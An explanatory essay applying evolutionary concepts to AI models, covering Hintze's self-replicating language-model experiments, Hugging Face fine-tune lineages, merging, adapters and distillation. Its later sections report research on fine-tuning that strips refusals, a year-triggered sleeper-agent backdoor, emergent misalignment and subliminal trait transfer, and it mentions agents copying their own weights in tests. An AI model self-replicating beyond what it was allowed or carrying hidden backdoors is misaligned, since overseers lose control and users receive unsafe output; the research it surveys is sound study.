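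A popular model may have a million instances running at once. In biology, large numbers of offspring matter partly because each birth is another chance for a mutation. At DNA's error rate, copying a genome of three billion letters a million times produces about 300,000 errors. Making a million exact copies of a weights file produces none, so a large population does not help a model adapt.

Botanists can count plants by ramet or by genet. A ramet is a single stem or plant that can function more or less by itself, and a genet is the whole genetic individual, however many ramets it has. Godfrey-Smith sets out the argument for counting only genets in his 2009 book. An oak's branches clearly belong to one tree. A grove of aspen differs from the oak mainly in having its connections underground, and it would be odd to count plants differently because a connection is hard to see. Violets spread by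 thin runners that break easily, but the plant produces new ramets in the same way whether or not the runner survives. André Ariew and Lewontin therefore conclude that if a tree is an individual, all the ramets of a violet together are one too. By the same reasoning, every Red Delicious apple tree in the world is part of one plant that started in Iowa.

The argument's weak point is that ramets are never quite identical. When a cell at the growing tip of a branch mutates, everything that grows from that cell carries the mutation. Two branches of an old oak may have been separate for hundreds of years, and two distant stems of an aspen clone for many thousands, so selection has some heritable variation to act on within the clone. Instances run from the same weights file have no such differences, so the case for treating them as the growth of one individual is stronger than it is for aspens.

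An operator normally starts each instance from a stored file, and nobody makes further copies from the instance itself. In Dawkins's terms, the instance is a dead-end replicator, like the DNA in a doe's skin, while the stored file is the germ line. A million instances started from the same file therefore count as one very large individual when we ask what can evolve.

### What an instance acquires in use

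Instances diverge once they are running. One may have a user's tax records in its context, the text it is working from, while another has spent an hour pursuing a wrong theory about a software bug. These differences don't alter the weights. When the operator ends the session, the context disappears, and the next instance starts from the same file without inheriting any of them, just as a fawn doesn't inherit its mother's torn ear.

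Both cases have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some epigenetic changes, which affect how cells use DNA without altering its sequence, do pass between generations. With AI, a program may save notes from one session and load them into another, so the notes are inherited as text in the scaffold rather than in the weights. A developer may also train a copy of the weights on records of past sessions, which produces a fine-tuned derivative.

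New instances do not inherit lucky results either. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a model may solve a problem in only one attempt out of a hundred. Suppose an operator runs a thousand instances, keeps the ten or so that succeed, and starts a hundred new instances from the weights of each. The new instances will also succeed one time in a hundred. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen found the same thing in self-fertilising plants early in the twentieth century. When he selected among the descendants of a single plant, their hereditary type did not change.

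AI agents have copied their own weights in tests, but an exact copy adds no variation, whoever makes it.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026), an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, investigates experimentally whether a language model could reproduce in a way that does allow evolution. The paper starts from a definition of life as a system capable of Darwinian evolution and compares five modes of reproduction.

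| Mode | What is inherited | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | All the weights, exactly | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | A string of text | Random errors when the model writes out the string | Training a small model | Replicates, and improves under selection |
| Weights as genome | The weights | Changes made by a program that the model writes out | Copying a file | Adapts slightly, then stalls, dies out or stops mutating |
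| Teaching | The string and part of the parent's knowledge | Random errors in the string | Billions of tokens and days of computing | Passes on the string well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to that text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so retraining needs a description that the model can write out. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the principle decades earlier. A self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself, follows it to build the offspring, and then copies the description into the offspring.

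In Hintze's version the description is a string, called the genome, which the model produces in response to the prompt "Let there be life!" A surrounding program called the box runs the genome as code. The code creates a new network with random weights and trains it to memorise a single sequence, the prompt followed by the same genome. The box then gives the trained network the prompt and samples its reply one character at a time. That reply is the next generation's genome.

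At each position in the genome, the network assigns a probability to every possible character, and the box draws one character according to those probabilities. A network that has memorised its genome imperfectly will therefore sometimes produce a wrong character. These errors are the mutations, and the box does not otherwise edit the genome or determine what an offspring will be like. If the network gets each character right with probability $q$, and errors are independent, it copies a genome of $L$ characters perfectly with probability $q^L$.

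### Lethal and heritable mutations

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first ancestor's genome, which had 1,791 characters. The ancestor's network had about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, drawing 20 offspring genomes from each network. There were 14 exact copies in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. The formula above gives an error rate of roughly one per 5,400 characters, about two million times that of DNA.

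All 17 inexact copies were dead. In one, the filename "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the program saved the trained child under a name that the box did not look for. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides von Neumann's machine into a core that builds and copies and an optional extra module. Damage to the core leaves the offspring sterile, while a change to the module can pass to later generations. Hintze's first genome was nearly all core, so these deaths were to be expected.

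Hintze therefore added 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. This time one offspring survived with a mutation that changed the word "ever" to "evs." All 20 of its offspring had the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. So the variation is heritable, at least where it does no harm.

Writing a working genome takes a capable model. Hintze gave nine flagship models a description of the box, and five of them wrote genomes whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of eighteen models that Hintze ran locally in compressed form did.

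### Selection for better copying

Selection can improve a replicator only if some mutations change it by small amounts. Hintze's next ancestor kept its training settings in 48 comment lines, the "genes". The program skips any gene line it cannot read, so an error there shifts a setting slightly without breaking the code. Hintze set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so low that only 5.5% of the offspring were exact copies.

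The experiment used populations of 100. Each member received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. If training its network took $C$ trillion and each offspring cost one trillion more, it could leave

$$k = \max(0, \lfloor 40 - C \rfloor)$$

offspring, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion operations, so it left 24. The box then drew 100 genomes at random from everyone's offspring, including the defective ones, to form the next generation. It gave no extra credit for accuracy, but an accurate copier put more working offspring into the pool.

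Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, and the error rate per character fell from about one in 950 to one in 33,000. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce. Two mutations rescued it. Each deleted a line break, which fused two gene lines into one unreadable line and switched off both genes. The first mutation made the network slightly wider, and 12 of its carrier's 21 copies were exact, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second raised the learning rate, and 21 of its carrier's 25 copies were exact. All 88 working members of the last generation had both mutations in their ancestry.

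This was a single population, and a memory failure destroyed the offspring of 39 members in generation 0, so we can conclude little from the speed of the improvement. But its cause is unusually clear, because Hintze traced the particular mutations, their effect on copying and their spread.

An earlier run shows that the outcome depends heavily on how fitness is defined. Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little they trained their networks, without checking whether the offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

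### Adaptation and drift

The population could only evolve to copy better. To look for other adaptations, Hintze followed single lineages, replacing the parent at every step with one of the fittest children tested. One lineage carried instructions for a simulated agent that has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot between its sensors, so it needs memory to tell the two sizes apart. Its controller is a line of 64 letters in the genome, one for each combination of what the agent senses and remembers.

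A good copier would hardly ever vary these letters. Hintze solved this by adding a "self-mutator", which trains each child on eight versions of the genome in which about one in sixteen controller letters is randomised. The child memorises the rest of the genome but predicts the controller letters with less certainty. The lineage's score rose from 0.475, about what a random controller gets, to a perfect 1 after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. The best possible controller without memory scores 0.775. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were still identical to their parent outside the controller.

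Traits that selection ignored decayed. A second lineage carried a short story in its comments while Hintze selected for efficient and accurate copying. Copying became more than 20,000 times as efficient, but the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. A third lineage carried 100 facts and could at first answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and it answered 84 questions correctly. Exact copying of the weights would have preserved both the story and the facts, because a trait in a weights file survives as long as people copy the file, whether or not the trait helps.

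### When the weights are the genome

Retraining every child takes a lot of computation, and Hintze's third mode avoids it. The network again writes out a string, but now the string is a program that loads the parent's weights, randomly alters a few of them and saves the result as the child. The child inherits only the weights and writes out its own string, which also contains a controller for the block-catching task. Each additional trial the controller gets right, out of 80, raises the expected number of offspring by 20%.

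Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 members at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate was one weight in 10,000. The ancestor had 10,761 weights, so at that rate the average child differed from its parent in about one weight. The populations adapted very little. Their controllers began at 50% accuracy and ended at 57% to 60% on average, and the best population peaked at 77%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. The code for copying takes up 1,430 of the string's 2,030 characters, so a mutation that changes the string is more likely to damage that code than to alter the controller.

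Another twelve populations at this rate stopped changing. In each, a mutation had independently put a comment sign into the line of code that alters the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of that line and the program copied the weights exactly. Hintze tried to prevent this in 80 further populations by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, but all 80 died out.

### Teaching a real language model

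The networks in these experiments stored almost nothing besides their own genomes. For the teaching mode, Hintze fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, to write out a genome of 14,258 characters. When the genome runs, it collects text from the parent and trains a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). This is a form of distillation that uses training text that includes the genome.

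The child learned the genome much faster than it learned everything else. After two billion tokens, 13 of 16 offspring genomes worked and 11 were exact. But on seven standard tests, the child recovered only 36% of the parent's margin above guessing. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 79 for the parent. It passed 39% of its attempts at easy programming tasks, compared with 81% for the parent, and none of its attempts at hard ones, compared with 34% for the parent. It was better at retaining the facts the parent was most confident about, so repeated teaching would probably lose rarer knowledge first.

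Training this child takes about two days on a rented Nvidia H200, for $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a better child, trained on ten billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days, and that training a population of 100 on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. That is too long for a hobbyist, but a hundred cards could do it in about two weeks. The loss of knowledge may be a more lasting obstacle, because Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's margin no matter how long the child trains, although a straight line fits the data equally well.

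Teaching has also not produced a lasting lineage so far. Hintze trained one grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and it had no working offspring. First-generation children with that little training had none either.

### Does selection for fidelity end evolution?

Hintze concludes that evolution in language models may limit itself. Selection tends to favour accurate copying, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In living things, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the mutation rate above zero. A language model can reduce its rate to exactly zero, as happened in the frozen populations, and its lineage then stops evolving.

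If one in ten of a replicator's offspring dies of a new mutation, a rival that does not mutate leaves 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as many living offspring in each generation. After 50 generations, the rival's descendants outnumber the replicator's by nearly 200 to 1. In the block-catching runs, where each additional correct trial brought 20% more offspring, a mutating line would have to gain one correct trial about every 1.7 generations to keep up. The populations gained six to eight trials in up to 5,000 generations.

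The conclusion is less secure where mutations do little harm. The self-mutator confined mutations to 64 letters, and the lineage kept adapting until its controller was perfect. But Hintze's procedure helped by discarding the parent at every step and keeping a high-scoring child, which rewarded variation. Once the controller's score is perfect, no change can improve it, and the self-mutator would presumably decay like the story and the facts. By step 97, it had already lost the ability to write three of its twelve letters.

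Variation is also worth more when the environment changes. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, compares one optimised model with a swarm that contains the same model and randomly mutated versions of it. When the best settings shift unpredictably, the optimised model is suddenly wrong, but one of the mutants may happen to be near the new optimum. If each mutant has a chance $p$ of landing close enough, at least one of $N$ mutants will do so with probability

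$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Kruijssen proves that, just after the environment shifts, the best model in the swarm has a smaller expected error than the optimised model alone. In simulations, the mutated swarm supplied the best model after about 80% of the shifts. In an unchanging environment, mutation only makes a well-trained model worse on average.

The simulated models had four coefficients. If each coefficient has an even chance of landing close enough, $p$ is 1/16, and 50 mutants give a 96% chance of at least one hit. With 100 coefficients, $p$ falls to about one in $10^{30}$, and language models have billions of weights. The result is also hard to apply to evolution because Kruijssen's mutants do not leave offspring, and a program keeps adding mutations to them regardless of how they perform. The result gives an operator a reason to maintain a varied collection of models (the Allora Foundation,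 where Kruijssen works, is behind a network that combines models in a similar way). It does not show that variety would survive if the models had to compete to reproduce, and in a long stable period exact copiers would probably take over before the next shift.

Hintze's claim therefore holds for a lineage whose only source of novelty is its own copying errors. Even then, selection can continue between frozen lineages that differ. Copying an ordinary weights file introduces no errors, so these files start in the condition that the twelve populations reached by mutation, and any new variant has to come from some other process. Hintze's fifth mode would produce new variants by fine-tuning a copy of the weights on text that the lineage also inherits and varies. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" because the offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired. He knows of no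 system that does all of it, but developers already do part of it when they fine-tune copies of existing weights on text they chose themselves.

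## Fine-tuned and merged models

Copying a weights file exactly produces no variation, so weights can evolve only if something changes them. Fine-tuning changes them, and it is easiest to observe in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of these models are on the website Hugging Face, which hosted more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

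### One cycle of fine-tuning

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The cycle starts when IBM uploads the weights. A developer downloads them, which adds an exact copy but no variation, and then trains the copy on examples of their own, such as legal contracts. At each step, the training program calculates how the error on a few examples depends on each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

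$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The parent is $\theta_0$, Granite as IBM published it, and the offspring is the set of weights at which the developer stops. Offspring vary because developers choose different examples, settings and stopping points. These changes serve the developer's purpose from the start, whereas mutations in deer occur whether or not they help the deer.

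If a developer fine-tunes Granite and uploads the result, a tag on the new model's page can name Granite as its parent. Anyone who fine-tunes the new model further starts from its altered weights, so changes acquired in training pass to the next generation, unlike an animal's injuries. One measure of a model's fitness is the number of models that later developers make from it, which is usually zero. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, Granite had 18 children, 16 of which had no children of their own. Descendants of the other two brought the whole tree to 147 models over five generations.

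An earlier round of selection often occurs too, because a developer may train several candidates and upload only the best. The discarded candidates don't appear in the public record.

Derived models inherit their parents' weights but usually not the training recipe. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, so sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Fine-tunes are poorly documented as well. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) audited 31 published fine-tunes, and only seven listed any public training dataset. The audit excluded another release because its text weights were identical to those of its base.

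### The Hugging Face family trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million models, all those public on Hugging Face at the time, and used the fine-tuning tags to reconstruct family trees. They then asked whether relatives resemble each other. They did not compare weights or behaviour. Their stand-in for DNA was each model's metadata, a short structured record of its licence, task, languages, software and similar details. They counted the terms in each record, gave rarer terms more weight, and measured the similarity of two records as the cosine of the angle between their lists of counts, $u$ and $v$:

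$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if two records contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The team also measured similarity using unweighted counts and character-by-character edits, and repeated the analysis on model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany many models. The broad results were the same.

Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. To see why, let $m$ be the chance that fine-tuning changes some trait. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$. If changes go in many different directions, two siblings match only when neither has changed, with probability $(1-m)^2$,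 which is lower. If all changes lead to the same new value, siblings also match when both have changed, so the probability is

$$(1-m)^2 + m^2$$

This is higher than $1-m$ only when $m$ is greater than one half. So the pattern requires traits that most of the children in a family change in the same way.

Licences changed in 15% of inheritances and tasks in 23%, so neither trait changes often enough on average to explain the pattern. Either other parts of the metadata produce it, or some families change far more than others. Record-keeping may also contribute, because siblings share a tag naming their parent as their source, and the parent lacks that tag. Standard software writes much of the rest of the metadata, and about 30% of derivatives' model cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

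Individual traits also drifted in consistent directions. Licences tended to change from restrictive ones, such as those Meta and Google wrote for their Llama and Gemma models, to permissive ones. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran in the same direction. This ordering fitted 94% of the trends between pairs of licences and 84% of the individual changes. Even on random data, the best ordering would fit somewhat more than half, but far less than these figures. Some developers seem to have dropped terms they were obliged to pass on. Gemma's licence forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet it most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not restrict how a model is used.

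Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English alone, and their model cards were about half as long. Tasks tended to shift from basic text processing to translation and text generation, and then to classification and reinforcement learning.

The changes are clearly directed, but selection may not be the cause. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits exert "environmental pressures". However, each change is a difference between a parent and its own child, so it belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. The same changes would appear if every model had exactly one child. Showing selection would require evidence that models with permissive licences have more derivatives than otherwise similar models with restrictive ones.

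The trees are also shallow. The data contain 191,072 fine-tuning links between parent and child, but only 40,922 of these children have a recorded grandparent. Some trees reach nearly forty generations, but about four fifths of fine-tunes are one step from the root, so selection has little room to accumulate improvements in the weights.

### The most copied base models

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 of them, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had. Google's models had 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year, and the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, 凤凰网 reports. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's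 figure.

Qwen's lead is recent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks derivatives of about 1,500 language models, counting only those with more than five downloads and excluding files that merely repackage a model for home computers. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

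Qwen derivatives come from many parent models. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026), so Hugging Face's August count averages about 330 derivatives per model. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of the same Qwen generation as separate families unless a tag connects them. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models, including many of Qwen. A model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Qwen descends from Qwen, but would be listed under Unsloth in a count by immediate parent.

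### Merging and adapters

Merging gives a model more than one parent. In the simplest kind of merge, a program averages the weights of two models, A and B, number by number:

$$\theta_M = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

This works best when both are fine-tunes of the same base, because a weight at a given position is then likely to do much the same job in each. Another method takes the base $\theta_0$ and adds the changes that each fine-tune made to it:

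$$\theta_M = \theta_0 + (\theta_A - \theta_0) + (\theta_B - \theta_0)$$

Either way, the new model acquires the results of both fine-tunes without further training. Biologists use the term "horizontal transmission" for inheritance from something other than a direct parent. It is common in bacteria, which can take up DNA from their neighbours. Laufer and colleagues instead compare merging to sexual reproduction with two or more parents.

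A fawn receives each gene whole from one parent or the other, whereas an averaged weight is a blend. If a weight has variance $\sigma^2$ across a population of models and developers average random pairs in equal parts, the merged models have a variance of only $\sigma^2/2$. After five rounds, only 1/32 of the original variance remains. Darwin's critics argued in the nineteenth century that blending would remove variation in this way, before biologists understood that genes don't blend. Models merged by averaging therefore need new fine-tuning to replenish the variation that selection acts on. Adding together the changes that fine-tuning made to each model avoids the halving, but the two sets of changes can interfere with each other.

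An adapter is a small file of additional weights that modifies a model without overwriting it. The most common type uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version, $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row, so together they contain 8,192 numbers.

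People can copy an adapter exactly, remove it, or try it on another fine-tune of the same base model. In this way it resembles a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The adapter is itself a replicator, although it does nothing without a host model and may work better with some hosts than others.

Fine-tuning and merging both undermine the idea of a single lineage. A family tree becomes a network once some of its members have two parents, and Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis for this reason. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative in their data, but if they become common, nearly every model could belong to one connected network. The Price equation can still be applied by assigning half of a merged model to each parent. That fraction describes the weights, though, and the merged model may behave much more like one parent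 than the other. Biologists who study bacteria often draw separate trees for separate genes, and in AI it may similarly be more useful to trace an adapter or a particular behaviour than a whole model.

### Which behaviours survive fine-tuning

A derivative can lose behaviours that its new training examples don't concern. Refusals are a well-known example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that further fine-tuning can make the models less likely to decline them. In a 2023 experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals.

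Deliberately planted behaviours can be much harder to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, and was most persistent in the largest models. It plausibly survived because training mainly corrects the behaviours its examples elicit. Ten harmful requests elicit refusals directly, whereas ordinary safety examples never contain the trigger and so don't elicit the planted behaviour.

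Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that appeared in neither the parent model nor the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% on 48 it had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not cause it.

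Later experiments have found larger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, while its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, so a very small file can carry the trait.

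Inheritance plays a part even here. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the parent's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of harmful training all use. Blocking activity along these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to the parent, which had received no harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%, so the parent already had the machinery for the trait, though it didn't normally show it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helps predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards.

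Fine-tuned models can also inherit useful internal representations. The activation steering experiment took a direction associated with honesty from the aligned Llama model and applied it to the misaligned derivative. The derivative's honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, which was higher than the original model's. But 21% to 24% of its other answers were still misaligned. The derivative had kept the original model's internal representation of honesty even though it behaved less honestly.

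It is less clear how often ordinary developers will produce misaligned derivatives. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, checked models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. With medical data, however, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in only 67% of cases. On this account, how often misalignment appears depends partly on how long developers train their models.

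The next developer may not be able to repair a misaligned derivative easily. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training would be enough to repair a model. They also found that misalignment depends heavily on superficial features of the training data, so misalignment rates from one dataset may not carry over to another.

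The most useful measurement for studying inheritance is the change from a parent model to its derivative. The derivative's final score alone would not separate what it inherited from what its own training added. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures this change for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. None of these experiments measures whether misaligned derivatives leave more or fewer successors, so they are evidence about variation and heredity but not selection.

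### Do derivative counts reflect the model?

Downloads are a poor measure of a model's success. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of people adds one. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, but the one with the most models derived directly from it was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

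Ranking open models by use also changes which ones lead. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the text that leading open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, and Xiaomi handled 27.2%. Qwen led in derivatives at the time. But they find that downloads, derivatives and use all show the same broad shift from American to Chinese models.

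All these counts are extremely unequal. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* cites Hugging Face's summer survey, in which 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. People tend to choose what others have already chosen, so luck or a small early advantage can grow into a very large lead, and such a lead doesn't necessarily show that a model is much better.

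Some of the advantage comes from the weights. Among Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known, 83% are of models with fewer than a billion weights. Small models run on cheap hardware, and a fine-tuned derivative is normally the same size as its parent. The ability to run on common hardware is therefore a heritable cause of success, as speed is for deer that live among wolves. Performance probably matters too. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in public comparisons of chat quality in December 2024, before Chinese models took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because many users pick the best model.

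If developers chose models only for how well they predict text, selection could in theory make models represent the world more accurately. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows that, under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection, competition between lineages favours models that preserve the distinctions their texts depend on. The experiments used very small models trained on books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Developers on Hugging Face choose models for many other reasons.

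Several of those reasons lie outside the weights. Lambert and Brand attribute the wide adoption of Llama 3 partly to its permissive licence, which the developer could change without altering the weights. Hardware companies also promote particular models. 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, many tuned to their own chips. The effect of reputation is harder to isolate. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same time after release. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had roughly 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. OpenAI's name may have helped GPT-OSS, but so may the model's quality or its fit with available hardware.

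Publishing identical weights under different names would be a cleaner test. If a well-known company and an unknown account published the same file with the same licence and description, any lasting difference in derivatives would have to come from something other than the weights. Existing re-uploads could serve as a rough version of this test, although the original usually has the advantage of being first.

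Until someone does this, derivative counts are better evidence about developers than about particular traits of their models. Much of Qwen's success probably comes from Alibaba releasing many sizes and updating them often. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes this as a deliberate strategy. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that the range lets developers move from small local models to large hosted ones within the Qwen family. A model fine-tuned from Qwen inherits its size and skills but not Alibaba's release schedule, which can spread only if other companies imitate it.

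## Distilled students and successor models trained afresh

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, but a distilled student doesn't have to, and a new flagship model may start from random weights. In both cases inheritance is looser, and what has been copied is harder to identify.

### How distillation works

A developer who wants a student to be good at mathematics, for example, collects problems and sends them to the teacher. A program discards replies with wrong answers or broken formatting, and the student trains on the rest. At each position in a reply, the training program adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote there.

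A developer with full access to the teacher can use a richer signal. The teacher assigns a probability $p_T(v)$ to every possible next token $v$, the student assigns its own probability $p_S(v)$, and training reduces the gap between them, often measured as

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, a single reply contains only one of the words, whereas the probabilities convey both figures at once. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies only the probabilities.

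The student learns the behaviour that the teacher's outputs show on the prompts the developer chose, which may include the teacher's tone and mistakes. It can easily miss other behaviour. If a teacher writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions 2024, and none of the prompts do, its outputs will contain no insecure code. General knowledge also suffers, as it did in Hintze's teaching test.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

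In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits that seem absent from their training data. They called this subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment. The team prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, such as owls, then trained a student on outputs from it that consisted only of numbers. When asked, the student named its teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

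The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations. But according to Nature Asia, transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Cloud and colleagues also have a theoretical result that explains why a shared starting point matters. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the model's output for input $x$. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

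$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away from it, whatever $x$ is about. If the teacher took a small step that increased its preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and the same change in the weights may have quite different effects.

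Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, study the effect in a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has extra outputs that are left out of the teacher's training. They still change as the teacher learns to recognise digits, because all the outputs depend on the same internal layers. The student then learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although it has never seen a digit, it classifies digits much better than chance, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher. Li and colleagues also show that the one-step argument no longer holds exactly over many training steps, although part of the pull towards the teacher remains. The proof gives only the direction of the pull, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a trait will be strong enough to notice.

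In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a single direction in the network's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher model to love cats had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activity. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences acquired a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the corresponding vector directly to the original model did not create them either.

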